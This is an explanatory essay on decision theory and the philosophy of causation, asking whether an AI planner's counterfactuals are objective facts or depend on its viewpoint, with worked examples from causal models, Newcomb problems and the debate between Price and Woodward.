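# Are the counterfactuals an AI plans with facts about the world or features of its viewpoint?

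## What planning requires and where its counterfactuals could come from

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by comparing what would happen under each available action. The agent will take only one of these actions, so its conclusions about the others concern events that never occur, such as meeting traffic on a road it does not take. Planning therefore requires counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different.

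Where an agent's counterfactuals come from is less obvious. They may be facts about the world, which the agent could learn from data as it learns the boiling point of water. Or they may depend on the agent's own situation and design, in which case its builders have to specify them along with its goals. Philosophers argued over versions of this question long before planning machines existed. It is somewhat urgent for AI because, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), other agents can copy or inspect a program's code and weights, which puts AI systems in situations people rarely face.

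The standard rule for planning is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome o a number U(o) for how much it wants that outcome, weights the number by the outcome's probability if it performs action a, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if I did a) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who decides not to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is to treat the result as settled whatever he does, when studying would have raised his chance of passing.

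Everyone agrees that the student made a mistake, but people disagree about what the "if" should mean instead. Probability theory offers conditional probability, where P(o | a) is the probability of o given that a has happened. But an action can be evidence for an outcome without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second. An agent that plans with conditional probabilities can therefore treat an outcome as an effect of an action that is only evidence for it.

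In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) leave the "if" in the expected-utility formula blank for each decision theory to fill in. They quote the philosopher James Joyce, who describes rival decision theories as "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". On that description, the theories share an account of value but fill in the blank differently. Here, an agent's counterfactual structure means everything that determines its answers about what would follow from each action open to it.

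### Structural causal models and the three causal levels

Most of the precise work on these questions uses structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. A structural causal model is a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and background noise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) lists its parts: background variables U that come from outside the model, variables V that the model explains, one function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution over U.

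Their smallest example has two dice. Somebody rolls them and reports only the sum X and the difference Y:

X ← U₁ + U₂
Y ← U₁ − U₂

Anyone who learns that the sum is 2 can infer that both dice show 1, so the difference is 0. In symbols, P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. If the person instead reports 2 whatever the dice show, that is an intervention, written do(X = 2). An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In the model, one replaces the equation for X with the constant 2 and leaves everything else alone. The dice roll as before, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is 1/6, the ordinary chance of a double. Setting X to 2, unlike observing it, therefore gives no information about the dice.

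A larger example shows the three causal levels. A quarter of a population has natural resistance to a disease. Hypertension appears only in resistant people, and doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of the rest. Resistant patients always survive if they take the drug, and 70% survive without it. The drug is always fatal to patients without resistance, and 30% of them survive if they don't take it.

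Level 1 concerns what people observe. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survived, against 32% of those who did not, so the drug appears to save lives. Level 2 concerns what follows from intervening. If a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive (the resistant quarter), and if she withheld it from everyone, 40% would. The drug kills more people than it saves. The Level 1 survival rates are misleading because doctors were giving the drug mostly to people who had good prospects anyway.

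Level 3 concerns what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. For example, about 2% of the patients who died without the drug would have lived if they had received it. The calculation uses the facts of the case to update the probabilities of the background conditions, then changes the equation for the drug and recomputes survival. No experiment can measure this percentage directly, because nobody can revive those patients and treat them.

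A fully specified model determines the answers to questions at all three levels, but data alone determine fewer of them. Pearl's 2018 paper *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* gives the example of a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. The shop can't work this out from sales records alone, because customers will react to the new price. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general theorem to this effect, and *Causal Inference* (2025) makes the same point by defining the field as a science whose assumptions go beyond those of purely associational analysis.

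### Three readings of "if I did a"

In this notation, each of the main decision theories takes one line. Let D be the agent's decision, U the utility it ends up with, and Obs what it has observed. The formulas come from MacDermott and colleagues.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the outcome is expected to be, given the news that the agent performs the act:

E[U | D = d, Obs = o]

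This is a level 1 quantity. One could estimate it by watching similar agents face the same choice and recording what each saw, did and got.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would bring about, holding fixed whatever they do not cause:

E[U | do(D = d), Obs = o]

That needs level 2. In principle, a randomised trial in which an experimenter assigns actions to similar agents would supply it. But the experimenter has to assign the actions from outside the system, so that nobody who predicts the agents' behaviour could have foreseen the assignments.

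CDT is older than the do-notation and has other formulations. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed that the agent replace the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional sentence, "if I were to do a, then o would happen". Lewis later moved the causal relations out of the conditional and into dependency hypotheses, each a complete statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The agent assigns probabilities to these hypotheses, so it is unsure which counterfactuals are true in the same way that it might be unsure about the weather.

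Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, ranks outputs of the agent's decision procedure by what would follow if every instance of that procedure gave that output. Their illustration is a pair of calculators working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly will too, even on the far side of the universe, because both compute the same function. An agent's decision may have the same standing, with a predictor's simulation or a copy playing the second calculator. In MacDermott and colleagues' version the agent intervenes on its policy D̃, the rule by which it maps what it has observed to what it does:

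E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

In functional decision theory (FDT), the intervention affects everything that runs the same rule, and the agent no longer conditions on its observations. Like causal decision theory, FDT uses a level 2 (interventional) quantity, but it intervenes on a logical variable (what a certain program outputs) instead of a physical one. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that learning what depends on a program's output, through observation and experiment, was perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In 2023, MacDermott and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn what it needs to know.

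In most everyday choices, the three formulas give the same number because every correlation between the act and the rest of the world runs through the act's effects. They can give different numbers in Newcomb-like problems, where the payoff depends on a prediction or copy of the chooser. In the original problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a clear box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A reliable predictor has filled the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the clear one behind. Taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000 whatever the closed box contains, yet people who take only the closed box nearly always end up richer than those who take both.

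### A dilemma against a copy

The prisoner's dilemma against a copy is a Newcomb-like problem with simpler numbers. Two instances of one program each choose to cooperate or defect, without contact. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Each instance cares only about its own points.

Let q be the probability that the copy's choice matches the agent's, whichever option the agent chooses. An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's, so it uses q as the probability of a match for both options. A CDT agent reasons that its choice does not affect the copy's, so it assigns the copy a fixed probability p of cooperating and uses p to evaluate both actions.

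| | Cooperate | Defect | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | q(1) + (1 − q)(−1) = 2q − 1 | q(0) + (1 − q)(2) = 2 − 2q | Cooperate if q > 3/4 |
| CDT | p(1) + (1 − p)(−1) = 2p − 1 | p(2) + (1 − p)(0) = 2p | Defect, by 1 point |

If the copy matches nine times in ten, the EDT agent values cooperation at 0.8 and defection at 0.2. The CDT agent defects for any p.

More data wouldn't settle the disagreement between the CDT and EDT agents, because they can hold exactly the same joint probabilities and have the same goal. The CDT agent can accept that the copy will almost certainly do what it does, but it ignores this correlation when it compares its options. An EDT agent might object that 2p is an unrealistic value for defecting, since an agent that defects against a near-perfect copy should expect to get about 0. The causal decision theorist will reply that defecting is worth one more point whatever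 the copy chooses.

FDT gives a third calculation, which depends on why the two choices match. Suppose that with probability s the copy runs the agent's own procedure without error, and otherwise it tosses a fair coin. An FDT agent imagines the copy's output changing along with its own only in the first case, and gets s for cooperating and 1 − s for defecting. Since q equals (1 + s)/2 here, these are the same numbers EDT gives. If the same q came instead from a condition that pushes both players the same way without either one running the other's reasoning (a brain lesion is the stock example), EDT's arithmetic would not change, but the FDT agent would go back to a fixed p and defect.

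### Four parts of counterfactual structure

The copy dilemma varies only some of what an agent's counterfactuals depend on. It helps to divide counterfactual structure into four parts:

1. how variables outside the agent depend on one another;
2. which variables and actions count as interventions;
3. what the agent holds fixed when it imagines choosing otherwise;
4. which baseline an objective compares outcomes with.

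Scientists ordinarily use "causal structure" to mean the way variables outside the agent depend on one another. For example, a fall in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and also brings a storm. An agent that expects to cause storms by drawing mercury out of barometers is mistaken, and a few trials would show it. The drug's effect on patients without resistance is also part of this causal structure.

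What counts as an intervention can be ambiguous even in do-notation. MacDermott and colleagues observe that a causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. Usually the variable's description makes both obvious. In the dice example, though, "setting the sum to 2" could mean misreporting the sum as 2, which leaves the difference unchanged, or turning both dice by hand until they sum to 2, which makes the difference 0.

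The same ambiguity is more serious in the copy dilemma. An intervention on the agent's policy could mean physically changing the compiled program in one machine, which leaves the copy as it was, or changing how the source code compiles everywhere, which changes the copy too. MacDermott and colleagues draw a separate causal graph for each intervention, and each graph is correct for the intervention it represents. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, trace the problem to the boundary that an agent draws around itself. Choosing the highest-scoring action assumes that outcomes are a function of the action, but when an agent has copies in its environment, more than one thing could count as "the action".

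Then there is the matter of what stays fixed. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, work through a model with three equations:

X ← U_X
Y ← X + U_Y
Z ← X + Y + U_Z

The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background terms are 1, 1 and −1. Suppose we want to know what Z would have been if Y had been 3. An intervention keeps the background terms and replaces the equation for Y with Y = 3, so X is still 1 and Z is 3. A backtracking counterfactual keeps the equations and changes the background terms, so the higher Y must come from a change in X, in U_Y or in both. If it comes entirely from X, then X was 2 and Z is 4. If X and U_Y share the difference equally, Z is 3.5. All three answers use the same model and the same observed facts. Von Kügelgen and colleagues regard the two kinds of counterfactual as suited to different tasks and do not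 try to show that one is better.

Judgments about causes can change in the same way. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses a standard case in which two people throw rocks at a bottle and only one rock hits it. If the nearest alternative to what happened is a world where neither person threw, then the bottle would have survived had the person who missed not thrown, and that throw counts as a cause of the breakage.

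A planner must also decide whether to hold fixed what it has already seen. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. One holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1 million in the other only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. EDT and CDT agents who see the million treat it as settled and take both boxes. An FDT agent evaluates its whole policy without conditioning on having seen the money, so it leaves the $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who would take both boxes average $11,000, and agents who would leave the $1,000 average about $990,000.

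This case also shows that choosing an intervention is separate from choosing what to hold fixed. MacDermott and colleagues consider a version of CDT that picks policies without conditioning on observations but keeps the ordinary physical notion of intervention. This agent leaves the $1,000 in the transparent problem and still defects against its copy. So the choice in the transparent problem depends on whether the agent holds its observations fixed, while in the copy dilemma, for agents that reason by intervening, it depends on whether the intervention also changes the copy's choice.

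Many goals require a baseline because they are comparative, such as avoiding harm, making a difference or leaving things no worse. In Pearl's legal example, a civil court holds a defendant responsible for an injury if it probably would not have occurred but for the defendant's action. The court must therefore compare the real world with one in which the action did not take place. Someone has to decide which world that is, as the drug example shows. Of the patients who went without the drug and survived, only about 11% would have survived treatment. The doctors who withheld the drug therefore saved nearly nine in ten of these patients compared with a policy of treating everyone, but none compared with a policy of treating no one. Both figures follow from the same causal model, so an agent with the goal "save lives relative to the baseline" would behave differently depending on which baseline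 its designers intended.

### Fact about the world or feature of the viewpoint

The default view is that counterfactuals are facts about the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), people normally think of causal relations as objective features of the world. Bareinboim and colleagues likewise presume that mechanisms exist whether or not anyone can discover their form. Lewis's dependency hypotheses fit this view well, since they turn an agent's doubts about its options into doubts about which causal facts hold. If this view is right, two agents whose counterfactuals disagree cannot both be correct, though the data that would show which one is wrong may be unavailable.

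The rival answer is that counterfactuals are a feature of the agent's viewpoint, so two agents with all the same information could differ over what would follow from an action without either missing anything. Joyce's phrase about epistemic perspectives suggests this view. So does Yudkowsky and Soares's description of the scenarios an agent imagines as mental or computational tools, like notes on scratch paper, which need not be possible worlds existing independently of any mind. But their description supports the view less than it may seem to, because a tool such as a map can still be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares also require an FDT agent's graph to describe accurately how changing a logical variable would affect other variables, which makes sense only if there is something for the graph to be accurate about.

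The two answers may also be right about different parts of counterfactual structure. How a drug acts on a patient without resistance is plausibly a fact about the world, while the baseline in an objective is plausibly something a designer has to choose. What counts as an intervention and what to hold fixed are harder to classify. For example, an agent could know everything about drugs, dice and barometers and still have no answer to whether it should imagine its copy's choice changing with its own.

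## Philosophical arguments about causation and the agent's viewpoint

Philosophers have disputed for more than a century whether causal relations exist independently of the agents who use them. In *On the Notion of Cause*, Bertrand Russell (1912) observed that the word "cause" never occurs in advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy. He concluded that physicists had stopped looking for causes because there are none, and he called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" that survives because people wrongly think it does no harm.

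Part of Russell's case was about time. Causes are supposed to come before their effects, but given the full state of an isolated system now, the basic equations of physics yield its earlier states as readily as its later ones. Nothing in the equations marks the earlier state as the one that produces the later. Farr and Reutlinger, in *A Relic of a Bygone Age?*, distinguish two things this "time symmetry" could mean. One is that running any lawful process backwards gives another lawful process, and on that reading they reject the key premise of Russell's argument. The other is that the laws make earlier states depend on later ones just as much as the reverse. They think this second reading is closer to what Russell meant and makes the premise far more plausible.

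The philosopher Nancy Cartwright replied in 1979 that agents need causes even if physicists don't. Her example, which Price retells in *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, is a letter from an insurance company whose customers live longer than other people. Buying the company's insurance doesn't make people live longer, but a law of association records only the correlation, so someone who planned with such laws alone might buy a policy for their health. Cartwright thought the difference between effective and ineffective strategies is objective, and concluded that causal laws must be objective too.

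The philosopher Hartry Field accepted that people need causal notions to choose strategies. But he found it hard to believe in causal facts beyond the facts of physics, partly because it is unclear how anyone would find out about them. He said that reconciling Cartwright's point with Russell's is probably the central problem in the metaphysics of causation. One way to reconcile them is to say that causal relations are how the physical world looks to something that has to act in it.

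### Ramsey's deliberating agent

In a 1929 manuscript, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote that, to an agent who is deliberating, any possible present choice is irrelevant to every past event and affects only the probability of future ones. The agent's present action is, in a sense, "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". For example, a neighbour who sees a woman carrying an umbrella can infer that she heard a forecast of rain. The woman can't make the same inference while she is deciding whether to take the umbrella, because she already knows what she heard and the choice is still up to her.

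Huw Price, the philosopher who has done most to develop Ramsey's idea, explains it through a conflict between knowing what you will do and still choosing whether to do it. It is odd to say "I know I'll vote for Obama, but I'm still making up my mind". Ramsey extended the point from knowledge to probability, holding that while an agent deliberates, she can't treat anything she knows as evidence about what she will choose.

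This gives Price an answer to Field. To an outsider, buying the insurance is evidence that the buyer belongs to whatever long-lived group the company serves. The buyer already knows whether she is in that group, so for her the purchase is no further evidence about how long she will live. Price can therefore explain why buying the insurance is an ineffective way to live longer, using only correlations and the special position of someone making a choice.

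Ramsey also thought that deliberation does not require counterfactuals in the strict sense. An agent needs her degree of belief in q given p, where p is something she can make true or false, and so not something she is trying to find out. In expected-utility terms, he interprets the "if" as an ordinary conditional probability held by someone who has not yet decided. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that counterfactuals are a by-product of the skill people use to deliberate, and arise when they apply it to choices they only imagine facing.

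The insurance case is easy, though, because the buyer knows which group she is in. If an unknown gene caused both a taste for insurance and a long life, her choice might be evidence about whether she has the gene. Ramsey needs the choice to be irrelevant to the unknown past as well as the known past, and Price notes that Ramsey gave no argument for this. In the 1960s the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett, who was interested in retrospective prayer, argued that people could coherently believe that they affect a past event, so long as they had no way of finding out about it before they acted. The agent in Newcomb's problem likewise cannot find out what is in the closed box before choosing, which is one reason the dispute over counterfactuals about one's own choice is so hard to settle.

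### Causes as means to an end

Price turned Ramsey's suggestion into a definition in 1991. As Popa (2016) quotes it in *Causal Projectivism, Agency, and Objectivity*, an event A causes a distinct event B if and only if ensuring A would be an effective strategy for a free agent who wanted B above all else. In 1993, he and Peter Menzies defended this agency theory by comparing causation with colour. On a familiar theory, something is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. That makes colour a secondary quality, one that has to be explained partly through people's responses. Menzies and Price held that causation is similar, but has to be explained partly through acting rather than seeing.

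Menzies and Price rely heavily on the comparison with colour in their replies to objections. One objection is that their theory confuses how people discover causes with what causes are. Experiments are a good way to find causes, but that doesn't show that agency is part of causation. Menzies and Price answer that the theory of colour makes the observer's response part of what redness is, and nobody thinks it confuses redness with the method of detecting it.

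The circularity objection looks more serious, because "bringing about" is itself a causal notion, so the definition seems to explain causation in terms of causation. Menzies and Price reply that children can learn what "bringing about" means from their own early experience of doing one thing and thereby achieving another, just as they can learn what "looks red" means from samples without already having a concept of colour. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) prefers to give up defining causation and to explain instead why creatures like us came to talk about it. This explanation requires our ancestors to have been agents, but not to have had a concept of agency, so it is not circular. The reply seems right, but it weakens the original position, because explaining why people talk about causes leaves open whether causation itself depends on them.

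The next objection concerns causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the movement of continental plates, which causes earthquakes. Menzies and Price say that the plates resemble things people can manipulate, such as a seismologist's model, in their intrinsic, non-causal features, and that we extend causal talk to the plates by analogy. James Woodward, who holds a rival theory, objects that small models often fail to scale up. A model resembles the plates in the relevant way only if the same causal processes operate in both, so the resemblance is itself causal. Price replies that Woodward also believes in causes inside the sun and in distant galaxies, so he must have some way of extending causal claims to them, and an agency theorist can use it too. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) raises a related worry, that the link between agency and causation can't account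 for all the conditions under which people use causal language.

People also object that the theory makes causation depend on human beings, as if there had been no causes before there were agents. The comparison with colour is most convincing as a reply to this objection. Sunsets were red before anything had eyes, because we apply our actual standards of redness when we describe them. Likewise, we can apply our actual standards of causation to the early Earth. Menzies and Price added that stronger or weaker agents would still recognise the same causes, because they would extend their concepts by the same kind of analogy. Only beings that can't act at all, like the intelligent trees Dummett imagined, would differ. Popa defends the theory similarly, arguing that all deliberation has a common structure, so the truth of a causal claim need not vary with an individual's powers or beliefs.

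Single cases raise a different problem. Jane Doe smokes and gets lung cancer. Avoiding cigarettes is an effective strategy for avoiding cancer, but it doesn't follow that smoking caused *her* cancer, since asbestos may have caused it. Or perhaps smoking did cause it, but asbestos would have caused it a little later if she had never smoked, so not smoking wouldn't have saved her. Papineau (2025) uses this example in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* against theories that reduce causes to probabilities. It applies equally to a definition that uses probabilities to determine which strategies are effective.

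The usual remedy is to build a structural causal model of the particular case, hold fixed the fact that the asbestos had not yet done its damage, and work out whether the cancer still depends on the smoking. An agency theorist could adopt this method, since it amounts to asking what an agent with finer control could have achieved. But someone has to choose which quantities to include in the model, and Papineau says it is debatable whether anything beyond practical convenience settles that choice. Jane can leave the matter open when she decides whether to smoke, because her decision depends on how likely smoking is to make the difference.

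### Price's reversed deliberators

Price later decided that he and Menzies had been wrong about how much causal judgments could vary between agents. In *Causal Perspectivalism* (2005), Price argues that creatures in a different situation from ours would apply the same causal concepts to the world with different results, mainly about the direction of causation.

1. An agent who deliberates must divide matters of fact into those its choice could settle, directly or indirectly, and those it holds fixed.
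2. Anything it knows, or could find out before choosing, has to go on the fixed side. The agent can't use the same fact as an input to its decision and also treat it as something the decision will settle.
3. What an agent can know in advance depends on its physical circumstances. Humans have memories and records of the past but can only make inferences about the future. Physicists trace this to the fact that entropy, a measure of disorder, was lower in the past.
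4. Humans therefore hold the past fixed when they deliberate, and look for the effects of their actions in the future.
5. The universe may contain regions where entropy is lower in the direction that we call the future. Intelligent creatures there would remember what we call the future, hold it fixed, and look for effects in what we call the past. Where we say that A causes B, they would say that B causes A.
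6. The basic laws of physics favour neither direction, so their perspective is as valid as ours.

If all six steps hold, the direction of causation depends on which way the deliberator faces in time.

Steps 3 and 4 have the best support. They give the physical explanation that Ramsey left out, and philosophers who disagree with Price on other points have worked it out in more detail. Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation*, argues that if the universe began with low entropy, the large-scale state of the present screens off correlations with the past, so that once this state is given, what happens next carries no further information about what came before. Fernandes, in *Deliberative Approach to Causation*, argues that a person who deliberates properly can never treat her decision as evidence for a past outcome she might want. Fernandes also traces this to asymmetries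 of evidence and entropy.

Price compares "cause" with "foreigner". People on each side of a border correctly apply the word to people on the other side. Foreigners are still real, and there are facts about how many there are and where they live that anyone can get wrong. But a traveller who finds that the foreigners have the same word, and use it for her, learns that being foreign is less objective than she had supposed.

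Price also thinks that causal viewpoints vary in more ordinary ways, because agents differ in what they can know before they act and in what they control. Woodward himself gives an example. A patient dies for lack of antibiotics, and a stranger in a distant city could have saved him by turning up with some. We don't say that the stranger caused the death, because we don't regard the visit as a serious possibility. In Price's terms, we treat the behaviour of distant strangers as fixed, and a speaker who treated it as open would make a different causal judgment.

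This example supports less than Price wants. Both speakers can agree that the patient would have lived if the stranger had come. They disagree only about whether that counterfactual is worth calling a cause. The case therefore shows that people's interests affect which counterfactuals they attend to, but not that interests affect which counterfactuals are true. The reversed creatures are different, since they and we would disagree about what depends on what.

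Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2026), in *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, are suspicious of evidence from such remote settings. They argue that our causal concepts work because they exploit certain features of the actual world, so we shouldn't expect them to be reliable in worlds without those features. This warning is reasonable for many thought experiments, but it applies less strongly to the reversed region, which has the same features as ours with the time order flipped.

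### Interventions without agents

Woodward's theory, interventionism, keeps the link between causation and manipulation but doesn't refer to an agent. X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, whether or not anyone exists to carry it out. Woodward defines an intervention by its causal properties. It must cut X off from its usual causes, as in Pearl's models, and it must also not affect Y except through X.

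Removing mercury from a barometer meets both conditions, whether a person draws it out with a syringe or it leaks slowly from the tube. A person's action can also fail to meet them, for example if she draws out mercury only on days when she feels a storm coming.

Woodward makes the same point against Menzies and Price with a placebo example. An experimenter freely gives patients a drug that does nothing, and they recover faster because somebody is treating them. Taking the drug remains correlated with recovery even though the experimenter acted freely, so free action isn't enough to reveal a cause. The correlation is misleading because the experimenter's action changed recovery by a route that bypassed the drug.

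Price accepts this almost entirely. He compares the development of causal judgment to a story by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in which a man in a tie shop learns to correct his judgments of colour for unusual lighting. People start by trusting their eyes, and a shared practice teaches them when not to. Price thinks agents similarly begin by treating their own actions as interventions and learn the exceptions later. On this point he and Woodward differ mainly over which notion comes first, agency or intervention.

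They disagree more sharply about whether anything in nature picks out one set of interventions. Woodward says that a causal relation would hold even if no human had ever existed, and that denying this would credit people with godlike powers to create connections by taking an interest in them. He also argues from evolution that if the world contained only correlations, animals would waste effort by distinguishing causes from them.

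Price answers the evolutionary argument by pointing to words like "here" and "now". A map of the world has no "here" on it, but anyone using the map has to know where they are. Concepts that reflect a creature's position can therefore be very useful to it. He also thinks Woodward is the one who assumes godlike powers, by treating the human viewpoint as correct and the reversed one as a mistake.

Price also presents Woodward with a dilemma about remote places. We assume that causation in a distant galaxy runs from past to future, as it does here. If the assumption rests on imagining ourselves acting there, it depends on our viewpoint. Otherwise, Price sees nothing to justify it. He imagines a region that we could reach only through one of two wormholes. Clocks sent through one would run in the opposite direction from clocks sent through the other. The wormhole an agent used would determine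 what the agent could manipulate in that region, and to what effect.

Popa argues that Woodward's theory isn't fully independent of agents, because on that theory X causes Y only relative to a chosen set of variables. Woodward's defence is that once somebody has specified the goals of an inquiry, which variables serve them is an objective matter. That seems a fair reply for most of science, but it means that at least one part of counterfactual structure, what the variables are, depends on a decision about goals.

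### Papineau's independent background influences

Papineau's account offers something within a distant galaxy that could determine which way causation runs there, which the dilemma about such galaxies assumes is impossible. He starts from the fact that researchers often infer causes from correlations without running an experiment, and asks what causation must be for this to succeed.

In his example, anxiety and weight are each correlated with hypertension but not with each other. If hypertension caused both, they would tend to rise and fall together. So anxiety and weight must each be a cause of hypertension, unless the researchers have missed a common cause. For example, social class could be producing both the anxiety and the hypertension. The inference uses no information about time order or agents.

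Written as equations, with W for weight, A for anxiety, H for hypertension, the e terms for background influences, and all the coefficients set to 1 for simplicity, the causal story is:

W = e_W
A = e_A
H = W + A + e_H

The same facts can be rearranged so that hypertension seems to come first:

H = e_W + e_A + e_H
W = H − (e_A + e_H)
A = H − (e_W + e_H)

The two sets are algebraically equivalent. But if the three background influences in the first set are independent of one another, those in the second are not, because e_H now appears in every line. Papineau proposes that this independence distinguishes the causal order from a mere rearrangement. On his view, X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in an ordered system of deterministic laws whose background influences are independent. An ancestor of Y is a variable that appears in the equation for Y, or in the equation for another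 of Y's ancestors. In the first set, weight and anxiety are both ancestors of hypertension, but neither is an ancestor of the other.

Independence alone isn't enough to fix a unique causal order. If the background influences are normally distributed with equal variances, another system starts with hypertension, sets W = H/3 + r₁ and A = (H − W)/2 + r₂, and also has independent background terms. Papineau acknowledges that people can contrive systems like this. He excludes them by requiring that the equations be genuine laws and fit into larger systems with further variables, and he leaves the detailed defence to a forthcoming book. His case for an objective direction therefore depends on those extra requirements.

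If they hold up, they change what the reversed region shows. Price's story changes both the creatures and their surroundings. Papineau points out that entropy-increasing processes seem to depend on the same kind of structure, laws plus independent starting conditions. In a reversed region the independent conditions would presumably lie at the end we call later, and causation would run backwards by our clocks even if nobody lived there. The creatures would then be right about their own region, but wrong if they described ours in the same way. To show that the direction of causation comes from the deliberator, Price needs two agents with opposite orientations who describe the same events differently and are equally correct.

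Papineau also thinks that agency theorists have the order of explanation backwards. If a gene caused both smoking and cancer, and smoking were harmless, smoking would still predict cancer. But that correlation would be a bad reason to quit, because rational choices need to make a difference to the outcome, and quitting would not prevent cancer. So an agent has to know what causes what before it can tell which action is rational.

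He recommends comparing outcomes with and without the action while holding the other causes fixed, then averaging over those causes. In the earlier drug example, the drug raises the survival rate of the resistant quarter of the population by 30 percentage points and lowers everyone else's by 30. The average effect is a loss of 15 points, which is the difference between the survival rates when nobody is treated (40%) and when everybody is (25%).

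Papineau also denies that actions are generally interventions. Wealthy parents are more likely to choose expensive schools, and wealth helps children in exams in other ways, so the parents' choices are correlated with another cause of the results. Ramsey's defender can reply that the parents already know how wealthy they are, so their choice gives them no further evidence about it. This reply works for wealth, but Papineau points out that background factors, "both known and unknown", can influence both choices and results. For the unknown factors, the defender must again rely on Ramsey's unargued assumption about the past.

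### Three ways a concept can depend on its users

The philosopher Jenann Ismael thinks that Price and Woodward are partly talking past each other. Ismael (2015), in *How do causes depend on us?*, separates three ways in which a concept can depend on the people who use it:

- **Pragmatic dependence.** The concept picks out something in the world, and facts about the users explain only why they bother to pick it out.
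- **Implicit relativization.** Whether a claim is true depends on the user's situation, although nothing in the wording shows it.
- **Indexicals.** The wording itself contains a term whose reference shifts with the speaker, such as "here".

Price's comparisons with "foreigner" and "near" suggest that the truth of a causal claim shifts with the speaker. Ismael thinks his argument supports only pragmatic dependence. She uses Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet where a different chemical, XYZ, fills the lakes and quenches thirst. Most people say that XYZ isn't water, whatever the inhabitants call it, because "water" refers to the stuff that plays that role for *us*. "Cause" may work the same way. If it refers to the relation that guides *our* decisions, the reversed creatures use the word for something else and do not disagree with us.

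When Ismael tried the reversed case on students and friends, their reactions were divided, and most had no strong view. She takes this to show that ordinary usage has never needed a rule for such cases. Competent speakers know that what counts as "near" depends on the speaker's position, but people can use "cause" correctly without suspecting that it depends on theirs. She concludes that Price is right about where the concept came from and Woodward about what makes causal claims true.

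She nevertheless agrees with Price that the direction of causation isn't part of the fundamental structure of the world. She compares it to simultaneity in relativity, where two events can be simultaneous in one frame of reference but not in another. For causation, she takes the frame to be Pearl's distinction between variables that a model takes as given and variables that it explains. All frames share a pattern of dependence that has no direction, and choosing which variables to take as given adds one.

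If Papineau is right, Ismael's frames are not all equal. An equation linking weight and hypertension can be solved for either variable, but on his account only one choice matches the world, because only one leaves the background influences independent and meets his further requirements.

*Pragmatist Realism about Causation* (DeWitt, 2026) draws a more realist conclusion from the same debate. Pragmatists about causation explain the concept through its use in human life, and some philosophers have thought that this commits them to perspectivalism, the view that causation itself depends on an agent's perspective. DeWitt disagrees, arguing that people identify causes through their concerns and practices but that the relation they identify is objective. He holds that Price's positive argument rests on an unacceptable premise, that a realist view based on Woodward's work survives Price's criticisms,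 and that Ismael's position is consistent with that view.

DeWitt's general point seems correct. People have the concept of poison because they want to avoid dying, but whether arsenic is poisonous to humans is a matter of chemistry and biology. Explaining why a concept is useful doesn't by itself show that the concept is partly about its users. To draw that conclusion about causation, Price also needs the premise that the reversed creatures' view of the same events is as valid as ours. Woodward needs his conditions on interventions to single out one set of causal relations, including their direction, without relying on an agent's viewpoint. Papineau's account would meet that need if the independence of background influences is an objective fact that holds in only one direction.

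### What carries over to a machine

Price's most dramatic example has little bearing on machines that people might build. A computer on Earth is in the same entropy gradient as its makers, and its memory holds only past inputs. On every view above, it should look for the effects of its actions in the future, so an engineer can design it to do so without settling the metaphysics of time.

His analysis of deliberation carries over better to machines, because it applies to anything that chooses. What a machine can know before it acts, and what it controls, may be very different for a person. Its designers determine much of both when they give it inputs and actions. This idea is made precise by formal models of agents whose causal structure depends on their available actions.

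Price's analysis constrains the machine's counterfactuals without fully determining them. It requires the machine to hold fixed whatever it could find out before choosing. But the machine can neither find out a copy's simultaneous choice in advance nor directly control it. It could treat that choice as fixed, or as something it settles indirectly by making its own, and both options are consistent with Price's account of deliberation. His account therefore leaves the agent's design to determine which option it takes, at least if no fact about the world does.

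The philosophers also disagree about whether a system that only observes could use causal concepts. Price (2024), in *The Practical Arrow*, stresses the difference between spectators and agents, and on his view a being that never acts is in no position to use them. On Papineau's account, one of Dummett's intelligent trees, which can observe but not act, could work out that smoking causes cancer, given enough statistics about the right variables. This disagreement is closer to being testable, because researchers can train a system on observations alone and then examine what it has learned.

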